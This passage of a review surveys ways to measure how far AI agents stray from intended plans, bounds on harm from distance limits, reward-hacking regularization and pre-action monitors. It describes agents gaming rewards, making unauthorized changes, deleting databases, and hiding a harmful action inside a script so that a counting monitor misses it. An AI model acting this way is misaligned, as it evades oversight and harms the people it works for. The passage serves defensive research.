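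A rule-based program searched the trajectory for each declared step. A run passed if all the steps the program could score occurred in the declared order, with any number of other actions in between. This resembles the common-subsequence distance, except that extra actions don't count against the run and a single missing or out-of-order step makes it fail. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

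| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Agents kept fewer of the longer plans, but an all-or-nothing test would produce that result even if they were equally faithful to every step. An agent that keeps each step with a probability of 0.81 would keep about 39% of plans with four or five steps, 26% of those with six or seven, and 15% of those with eight to ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on Mind2Web were close to this, at 39%, 31% and 10%. The decline was much steeper on ALFWorld, where Gemma-4-26B kept 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven, so it probably was less faithful to individual steps in longer plans.

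Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person, and 0.35 between the two people. The program therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but that agreement is weak. People can easily agree that an action edits code and still disagree about whether a whole run kept to its plan. Small differences in the table, such as the one between 27.4% and 23.7%, mean very little.

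The researchers also built programs that make the agent follow the structure of its plan. One has the model write a complete plan and then follow it without revision. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.56 but lowered it on WebArena from 0.47 to 0.37. Strict adherence seems to help when the agent can predict what it will find, and websites are often unpredictable. Another program, which carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result, achieved the highest success rate on ALFWorld, 0.92, but the extra attempts may explain much of that gain.

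An agent can also use a mismatch between plan and execution to decide where to start repairing its work. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) define a loss that adds up the failure to reach the goal, the divergence between the planned and actual trajectories, and the number of tool calls. The agent finds the earliest step at which the divergence reaches a threshold, keeps everything before it, and rewrites the rest. This is plan repair again, but a language model now finds that step by comparing the plan with evidence from the run. Without outside feedback, the method raised the score on 120 travel-planning tasks from 28.3 to 39.8 with Qwen3-235B and from 86.0 to 89.3 with Claude Opus 4.6. These gains support the method as a whole but don't separately measure the accuracy of its divergence term.

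### A person's recorded steps

A record of how a person did the task provides a complete reference without a planning model. For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) completed 794 of the 812 WebArena tasks themselves and wrote down every step. They compared these records with runs by two agents, both based on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One chose each action after looking at the current page, while the other wrote a full plan first and kept it in view.

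A language model judged whether two steps matched. It was instructed to answer 1 if they expressed the same intent and 0 if they didn't. "Search for flights" and "find flights" match, but two steps with different dates do not.

Such a judge removes many of the false alarms that make action distance crude. But it compares descriptions rather than effects, so it would probably match "extract the figures" to "export the figures" even if extracting them required an employee's password.

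The step success rate is the share of the person's steps that the agent matched. It corresponds to the missing-action half of action distance, because extra steps and step order don't affect it. The page-by-page agent scored 0.82, and the agent that planned ahead scored 0.58. The recovery rate is the share of departures from the person's path after which the agent rejoined it at a later step. The two agents' recovery rates were 0.36 and 0.31, respectively.

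Even on the tasks it completed, the agent that planned ahead matched only 63% of the person's steps. The remaining steps were unnecessary or done in a way the judge didn't recognize. One person's route is therefore a harsh standard for an agent that may have found another. The nearly equal overall success rates, 38.4% and 36.3%, would support the same conclusion, but they are inconsistent with the rates for individual websites, since none of those exceeds 13% and an average can't be higher than every rate it combines. Shahnovsky and Dror don't report checking the judge's decisions against human judgments.

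#### Steps that split

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared plans at a higher level, using 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had marked the essential stages. A language model turned these stages into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. GPT-5-nano then wrote its own plans for the same tasks, once in ordinary language and once in a formal planning notation. The same model judged how the steps in the corrected plans corresponded to those in the agent's plans.

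| Steps | Ordinary language | Formal notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human steps matched by one agent step | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps partly matched | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent steps with no counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The last two rows are the familiar missing and extra actions. Splitting is new, and the older distances measure it incorrectly. Suppose the human plan has the step "add the highest-rated activity to the wish list", and the agent's plan has "select the top result" and "add to wish list" instead. Comparing action names gives one missing action and two extra ones, although the agent intends to do exactly what the person did.

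When a plan failed, the agent could write a new one. The new plans matched the human ones less well, with one-to-one matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in formal notation. Yet agents completed more subgoals and tasks with the new plans, so moving away from the human plan seems to have been an improvement. But the instructions may account for some of the drop in matches. If the old plan was still usable, agents were told to list only the remaining steps, so a comparison with the whole human plan could count the finished steps as missing.

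Aghzal and colleagues agreed with 41 of the 50 judge verdicts they checked on whether a subgoal was complete, and with 43 of the 50 on whether the whole task was. This is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because the agents failed most tasks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would also have agreed with people more often than not. The check also didn't cover the step matching that produced the table. GPT-5-nano may have been too generous in finding matches, since it judged plans it had written itself.

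### An intent that changes

All the references so far stay fixed while the agent works, but principals often add a requirement halfway through, correct a detail or drop something they asked for earlier. An agent can then stray by following an instruction that is out of date.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem called IntentFlux. It takes tasks that already have a grader, such as programming problems and database queries, and spreads each one over a conversation. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements until the original task remains. Some of the withdrawn requirements are decoys, which the researchers kept only if obeying them would change the grader's verdict. The original grader then scores the agent's final answer. The benchmark therefore measures outcome distance over the goal facts, using the goal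 as it stands at the end of the conversation.

Eight models each did 125 tasks. They fully solved between 58% and 64% when they received the final task directly, and between 18% and 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Length alone explains little of this drop. The partial-credit score was 0.778 for the direct request, 0.734 after an equally long conversation in which nothing changed, and 0.469 after the conversation with changes.

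The researchers also checked their proxy for the principal's intention, which few of the other studies did. An audit recovered the intended final task in 95% of the 125 cases. Of 100 sampled messages from the simulated user, 96 faithfully expressed the planned change.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on a similar design. Each conversation contained up to six changes: two new details, two corrections and two switches from one task to a related one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Switches lowered accuracy the most. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% after two corrections alone and 87.5% after two switches alone.

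Three of the nine models scored between 56% and 84% on SWE-bench Verified without the changes and 0% with them. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including the one based on GPT-5.1, ran out of tool calls. Such an agent has failed, but it hasn't necessarily pursued the wrong intention, and a score based only on the outcome doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

Two further tests come closer to doing so. In the first, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 at the end of each turn what the user currently wanted. A separate judge marked 96% of its answers correct in conversations with two corrections and 82% in those with two switches. In the second, they restated at each turn everything the user had revealed so far. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with two switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on the direct request. In the IntentFlux tests, giving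 Qwen3.5-122B the exact final requirements raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549, well short of 0.778. It appears that agents lose track of what the principal wants, and that the outdated conversation still lowers their performance even when someone tells them.

Neither benchmark penalizes what the agent does before its final answer. An agent that emailed a client because of an instruction the user later withdrew would still receive full marks if its final answer was right.

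### Aligning a run with a process model

The studies of plans and recorded steps compare each run with a single list of steps. A principal who accepts several sequences of steps needs a reference that permits all of them, and conformance checking provides one. It comes from process mining, which uses records from business software to study how work actually gets done.

The reference is a process model, a diagram of which steps may follow which. It can include a choice between two steps, leave the order of others open, or allow a step to repeat, so a short diagram can represent thousands of acceptable sequences.

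To compare a run with the model, a program looks for the best alignment between the run and any sequence that the model permits. It goes through both from start to finish and has three possible moves:

1. If the next step is the same in both, it advances in both at no cost.
2. If the run contains a step that doesn't fit, it advances only in the run, at a cost of 1.
3. If the model requires a step that the run lacks, it advances only in the model, at a cost of 1.

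The alignment cost is the lowest possible total. If the model allows only one sequence, this cost is the number of insertions and deletions in Patrón and Birch's method, before any division. If the model allows more than one, the cost is the distance to the nearest allowed sequence.

In the running example, suppose the company's model requires the agent to get the figures with either tool, write the report with either tool, get approval and then publish. SUBSTITUTED is one of the permitted sequences, so its cost is 0. REORDERED has a cost of 2, because the early publication doesn't fit the model and the required publication after approval is missing. DELETING has a cost of 1.

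The next table compares these costs with the scores that the plans would receive under the methods used in the agent studies, assuming that the program or judge counts both ways of getting the figures as one step and both ways of writing the report as another.

| Measure | REORDERED | SUBSTITUTED | DELETING |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with phases | 0.91 | 1 | 0.93 or 1 |
| Declared plan kept | no | yes | yes |
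| Share of human steps matched | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check of the stated goal | pass | pass | pass |
| Alignment cost | 2 | 0 | 1 |

DELETING has two phase-compliance values because the result depends on how the program labels the deletion. In the coding study, actions outside any recognized phase went into a general category that doesn't seem to have lowered the score.

The measures in the first four rows are much better than the classical distances at accepting an equivalent tool, but no better at detecting a side effect. Two of the four detect the late approval, and at most one detects the deletion.

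Alignment handles all three plans sensibly, but someone has to write the process model, and it is easy to make it too permissive. A model that permits every action in any order gives every run a cost of 0. The partial orders that Li and colleagues inferred from successful runs could serve as a first draft, but they would turn habits into requirements. Like action distance, the cost treats every extra action alike unless the company assigns some moves a higher cost.

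Two of the agent studies already contain parts of the method. The program that Liu and colleagues used turns free-form actions into named steps, which any alignment requires. The check by Oota and colleagues is a strict version of alignment in which extra actions carry no penalty but any missing step fails the run. Both programs compare a run with a fixed order of steps, so both still count a harmless swap of two steps as a deviation.

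### Counting violations

A tester can also count how often an agent breaks a rule, which doesn't require a reference plan. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, reports an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs.

A distance measure is poor at revealing rare violations, because one bad action hardly changes the score of a long plan, and averaging over many runs hides it among harmless variation. Counting rule violations avoids this problem. It also doesn't penalize the agent for choosing its own route, and it shows which rule the agent broke, so someone can look up the incident and judge how serious it was.

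Counts can also cover conduct that no comparison of plans would reveal. An agent that doesn't report a missing file may have taken the same actions as one that does, with only the final message differing. An outcome measure would detect this difference only if the goal facts included an honest report.

A violation rate depends on the scenarios tested. If the tester designs them to tempt the agent, a rate of 4% doesn't mean that the agent breaks a rule on 4% of ordinary jobs. If the tester counts runs with violations, a run with one violation counts as much as a run with ten. An agent that refuses every task has a violation rate of zero, but its distance from the intended plan would be large because all the intended actions would be missing.

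The main advantage of a distance is that nobody has to foresee the violation. Suppose the agent follows the intended plan and then emails the figures to a competitor. If the company has no rule about sending out figures, the count of rule violations is 0. The one extra action still makes the action distance 0.20, which is high enough to prompt someone to check.

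## Whether a limit on distance would limit harm

Besides checking the runs with high distances, a company could set a maximum distance and forbid any plan that exceeds it. To know how much protection the maximum gives, the company needs a bound, which is a proof that any plan within distance *d* of the intended plan would do at most a known amount more harm than the intended plan would.

Planning researchers have rarely studied maximum distances between plans. Srivastava and colleagues define the problem of finding several plans that are all within a distance *d* of one another, but they enforce only minimum distances in their experiments.

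A maximum on causal-link distance or on outcome distance over the goal facts can't limit harm, because DELETING scores 0 on both and would pass any maximum. A maximum on action distance, or on some distances between states, can limit harm, but only under assumptions about what makes a plan harmful.

### A bound from counting actions

Suppose the intended plan has *n* actions, and neither plan repeats an action. The agent's plan contains *k* of the intended actions and *m* unplanned ones. The two plans have *n* + *m* distinct actions between them, so the action distance is 1 − *k*/(*n* + *m*). If this is at most *d*, and *d* is below 1, then

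*k* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*n* + *m*).

Since *k* can't exceed *n*, it follows that *n* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*n* + *m*), and therefore

*m* ≤ *n* · *d* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose that every action does zero or more harm and that a plan's harm is the sum of its actions' harms. Leaving out an intended action then never increases the harm, so the agent's plan does at most *m* · *H* more harm than the intended one, where *H* is the harm of the most harmful action available.

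With four intended actions and a maximum distance of 0.2, the formula allows one unplanned action, which is enough to delete the database. With 20 intended actions, the same maximum allows five.

A maximum strict enough to stop the agent from adding one harmful action, such as deleting the database, would also stop it from replacing one tool with an equivalent. If the intended plan has *n* actions, adding one gives a distance of 1/(*n* + 1), while replacing one gives 2/(*n* + 1).

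The bound also depends on *H*, which may be enormous. If losing the database would cost a million euros, an agent allowed one unplanned action instead of five could still cause that loss. Removing the agent's permission to delete databases would reduce the risk far more.

### When harms don't add up

The assumption that harms add up fails in several common cases. For example, the bound implies that REORDERED does no extra harm, even though the order of its actions causes harm that no single action causes.

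Repeated actions cause a similar failure, which counting each repetition separately, as *D* does, fixes.

Combinations of actions are harder to handle. If the company has two copies of its database, deleting either one does little harm, but deleting both loses the data. An action the principal didn't intend can also make an intended one harmful. For example, saving figures in a shared folder is safe until the agent makes the folder public.

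Finally, leaving out an action can do harm, as when an agent skips a backup. A maximum distance of *d* lets the agent leave out at most *n* · *d* intended actions, or four out of 20 when *d* is 0.2. A company could add a term to the bound for these omissions, but it would need to know how much harm each could do.

### A bound from visited states

A bound based on states uses visiting frequencies, the fraction of time an agent spends in each state, and doesn't need to assign harm to individual actions. Let μ(*s*) be the visiting frequency of state *s* under the agent's policy and ν(*s*) its frequency under the reference policy. Each set of frequencies adds up to 1.

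Suppose each state has a reward *R*(*s*), negative if the state is harmful, and a policy's value is the sum of each state's frequency times its reward. The difference in value between the two policies is then

|Σ (μ(*s*) − ν(*s*)) *R*(*s*)| ≤ max|*R*| · Σ |μ(*s*) − ν(*s*)|.

The inequality holds because replacing every reward with the largest absolute reward cannot reduce the total. The distance here is the last sum, which ranges from 0 to 2.

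In the running example, suppose the world stays as each plan leaves it and each step is weighted at 0.99 times the one before. The distance from the intended plan is then 0 for SUBSTITUTED, 0.02 for REORDERED and 1.90 for DELETING. This ranking is sensible. DELETING scores so high because the database is missing from every later state.

But the distance is also 1.90 if the fifth action only writes a line to a log file, because that line remains in every later state. The measure treats any two states as either identical or completely different. The bound is still correct for the log line, but far too loose to be useful.

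The bound for REORDERED depends on the largest absolute reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, publishing early lowers the value by at most 0.02. If a state could have a reward of −1,000, the bound rises to about 19.

### Training agents to stay close to a reference

In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the state bound to address reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. The reference is a "safe policy", one that performs reasonably well and doesn't exploit the written reward.

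Earlier methods penalized the agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the safe policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a car on a cliff road. Making a sharp right turn slightly more likely is a small change by this measure, but it can send the car off the cliff. They prove that in some environments a tiny change in action probabilities can lose almost all the achievable reward, while reaching the best policy requires a very large change.

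Their method instead penalizes differences in how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state. Since a program can't list every state in a complex environment, they train a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its scores to estimate the distance between the two policies, multiply that estimate by a weight, and subtract the result from the agent's reward. The agent can therefore still move far from the reference policy if doing so earns enough of the written reward to outweigh the penalty.

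They tested the method in four simulations:

- A robot waters tomatoes, but can also stand at a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered.
- Cars merge onto a motorway and earn a reward for high average speed, which they can raise by blocking the slip road.
- A controller gives insulin to a patient and earns a reward for keeping costs low.
- A government sets pandemic restrictions, with a written reward that ignores their political cost.

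The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better. The researchers chose the penalty weights by a rule that doesn't require knowing the true reward.

| Agent | Tomatoes | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe policy | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| No penalty | 2.35 | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | 4.59 | −55.1 | −460 | −23.1 |
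| Penalty on states | 6.89 | −1.34 | −159 | −10.6 |
| Penalty on states and actions | 6.84 | −1.25 | −182 | −11.9 |

In every simulation, penalizing differences in how often the agent visited each state worked better than penalizing differences in its action probabilities. But in the glucose simulation, the agent still did more than twice as badly as the safe policy. With the best possible penalty weight, it scored −48.9, which was better than the safe policy, but finding that weight required knowing the true reward. In the traffic simulation, results with the penalty on state visits varied so much that at least one run probably went badly wrong.

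Distance worked better as a warning signal. Laidlaw and colleagues divided the training runs into segments and used each distance to predict which segments involved reward hacking. The distance based on how often the agent visited each state scored between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing, and the one based on action probabilities scored between 0.79 and 0.98. This is good evidence that an agent exploiting its reward often ends up in unusual states, at least in these simulations.

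#### Rare states and poor estimates

A later version of the method uses a distance that is more sensitive to rare states, as Liu, Sun and Zheng explain in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). This distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ − ν)² / ν,

where the sum covers every combination of state and action. Suppose the reference policy reaches a dangerous situation once in 10,000 steps and the agent reaches it once in 100. That situation adds only 0.0099 to the summed difference in frequencies, but 0.98 to χ².

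Liu and colleagues prove a bound for this distance. Scale both rewards so that the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the written and true rewards under the reference policy, and *p* the agent's average written reward. The agent's true reward then exceeds the reference policy's by at least

*r* · *p* − √(1 − *r*²) · √(χ² − *p*²).

If *r* is 0.6, *p* is 1 and χ² is 1.25, the bound guarantees an improvement of 0.2. If χ² is 2, the bound falls to −0.2, so the agent may do worse than the reference. But the principal would have to know *r*, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

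The bound also applies only if the agent takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. In experiments, agents trained with the earlier method sometimes broke this condition because the network that estimated the distance had too little training. An agent can therefore appear close to the reference when it isn't. Training the network for longer reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues' method trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and it achieved better worst-case results. But they excluded from those results any trajectories that went where the reference never did, and reported their frequency separately. A principal should worry most about these trajectories, since no bound applies to them.

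#### When no penalty works

Sometimes no penalty weight prevents an exploit without also preventing useful improvements. Suppose a good new policy raises the written reward by 2 and is at distance 1 from the reference policy, while an exploit raises the reward by 10 and is at distance 3. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the reference only if the weight is below 2, but higher than the exploit only if the weight is above 4.

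*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests how often some weight on distance puts the good policy ahead of both the reference and the exploit. The experiments covered four grid worlds, two ways of choosing actions and two distances, with ten training runs for each of the 16 combinations. No run had such a weight in nine of the combinations, and every run had one in only two.

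This test compared finished policies rather than training new ones with the penalty. It also supported the researchers' case for a rival method, which rejects new training data if the agent currently estimates that learning from it would make its behaviour worse. Still, the result is a serious problem for distance limits. A hard maximum would do no better than the penalty whenever the exploit is closer to the reference than the improvement is.

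### Checking the limit during a run

A company that wants to stop an agent before it does damage needs a measure that works on an unfinished run. Action distance is unsuitable because it starts at 1, when the agent has done nothing, and falls as the agent completes the intended steps. Suppose the agent deletes the database straight after exporting the figures:

| Action taken | Action distance so far | Unplanned actions so far |
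| --- | --- | --- |
| export | 0.75 | 0 |
| delete | 0.80 | 1 |
| draft | 0.60 | 1 |
| approve | 0.40 | 1 |
| publish | 0.20 | 1 |

A maximum distance of 0.2 would stop this run before it began if the company checked it at every step, but the run would pass if the company checked only at the end. The deletion raises the distance by just 0.05, and the distance then falls as the agent does its ordinary work.

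Explicability scores also rise and fall during a plan. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a car turns left, parks and only then signals, so its score drops from 1 to 0.67. If an agent's first action alarms everyone and its next nine are normal, its score climbs from 0 to 0.90.

The number of unplanned actions never decreases, which makes it suitable as an alarm. It also shows when a run can no longer stay within a maximum distance. If the agent has taken *m* different unplanned actions, its final action distance will be at least *m*/(*n* + *m*), even if it completes every intended step. In the table, that minimum rises to 0.20 at the second step and stays there.

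The check has to come before each action. If the company allows *b* unplanned actions and blocks the next one, the extra harm is at most *b* · *H*, provided the harms are additive. If it counts each action only after the agent has taken it, the agent can take *b* + 1 unplanned actions, and the last may be the deletion.

Agents that run computer networks already use budgets in a similar way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a budget as "a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate, or roll back". The survey also recommends stopping when required evidence is missing or observations keep contradicting one another. It treats the maximum acceptable risk as a setting to calibrate for each deployment.

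Missing actions are harder to monitor, because an agent that hasn't made a required backup may still make it later. A supervisor can check for them only by examining the agent's whole plan in advance or by waiting until the agent says it has finished.

### A test of checks before each action

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check on language-model agents. A language model first drafted formal rules from written policies, and people corrected them. One rule requires an airline agent to confirm that a passenger hasn't flown yet before cancelling the reservation.

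For each task, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language, including what to do if a check fails. A verifier examines every path through the plan and sends it back if any path could break a rule. During the run, a monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule. The agent can see the remaining steps of its plan but doesn't have to follow them, so the system limits rule violations, not distance from the plan.

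The researchers ran 207 tasks with each of four models, and no run broke a rule. The monitor enforced the same rules that the test counted, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

A comparison on 50 airline tasks is more informative. The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time and counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it without a violation.

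| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan only | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan did little to prevent violations, presumably because some plans failed verification and agents didn't always follow the ones that passed. Blocking individual actions prevented violations, and in this case it didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed.

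On longer jobs with files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks with no safeguards and 18.6% with the full system. But only 11.6% of the runs without safeguards completed the task without breaking a rule, so a company that cares about its rules would still be better off with the full system.

He and colleagues also describe a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan. This is much closer to a maximum distance of 0, but the reported results come from the version in which the plan only guides the agent. No one seems to have directly tested a maximum distance for language-model agents.

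### Objections to a limit

The bounds limit the agent's harm only relative to the harm of the intended plan, so if that plan is dangerous, a plan close to it may be too. For example, the plans of the drivers who expected their brakes to work in sleet would have been poor references for the car.

The reference plan may also be impossible to carry out. In the example where the export licence has expired, every valid plan has at least two unshared actions, so a maximum of one would rule out all of them. If the company has a model of the agent's actions, it could use the repair method of Saetti and Scala to find the valid plan nearest to the reference plan, then measure distance from that plan.

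The reference is often a learned imitation of someone the principal trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that staying close to an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitation may assign too high a probability to an action the person would never take, so the penalty for taking it can be small.

The paper proposes as a remedy a pessimistic imitation that avoids anything the person *might* never do and asks for help. It proves that this can constrain the agent at least as strongly as the trusted policy would. However, the agent may find no acceptable policy and may keep needing human oversight.

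#### Blocking useful changes

A strict limit also stops an agent from improvising when it should. In tests by Oota and colleagues, for example, agents were less successful on websites when they had to stick to their declared plans.

Using a set of acceptable plans reduces this problem. For each plan, the supervisor counts the agent's actions that fall outside it, then takes the lowest count. Since none of the counts can decrease during a run, the lowest can't either, so it still works as an alarm. But the company has to be willing to accept every plan in the set, because an agent can follow any of them without raising the lowest count.

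#### Optimizing against the measure

An agent trained to maximize a reward will tend to use its allowance of unplanned actions on whatever raises the reward most. It may also do more with each action, for example by putting a deletion inside a script that the supervisor counts as one tool call. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the agents that went beyond their reference policies didn't need to intend any deception, because training rewarded them wherever the distance estimate was too low.

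The company can make this harder by counting actions where they take effect. A database server can record every deletion, whether it came from a separate tool call or from a script. Some effects, such as what a recipient does with leaked figures, will still happen outside the systems the company controls.

#### Weights and questions

Weighting actions by severity is probably the best improvement to a simple count. Suppose the company gives each action a weight at least as large as the harm it could do. If harms add up, the total harm of the unplanned actions can't exceed their total weight, so the budget limits that harm regardless of *H*. With a budget of 3, the agent could take three unplanned actions of weight 1 but couldn't make a deletion of weight 10.

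Actions that nobody thought of need a default weight larger than the whole budget, so that the agent has to ask before taking them. The limit then works much like a permission system with a small allowance for harmless extras. This makes it safer, but someone has to assess actions in advance.

Asking the principal to approve plans that exceed the limit also has drawbacks. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a day and ten of them would cause harm. If the limit stops nine of those ten and also 5% of the harmless jobs, someone has to review about 58 stopped jobs a day, only nine of which would cause harm. People who mostly see false alarms may start approving everything.

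Stopping can also do harm. If the intended plan is to take a website offline, update it and bring it back, an agent that reaches its limit during the update will leave the site offline until someone answers. The company therefore has to decide in advance where the agent can safely wait and where it should undo its work first.
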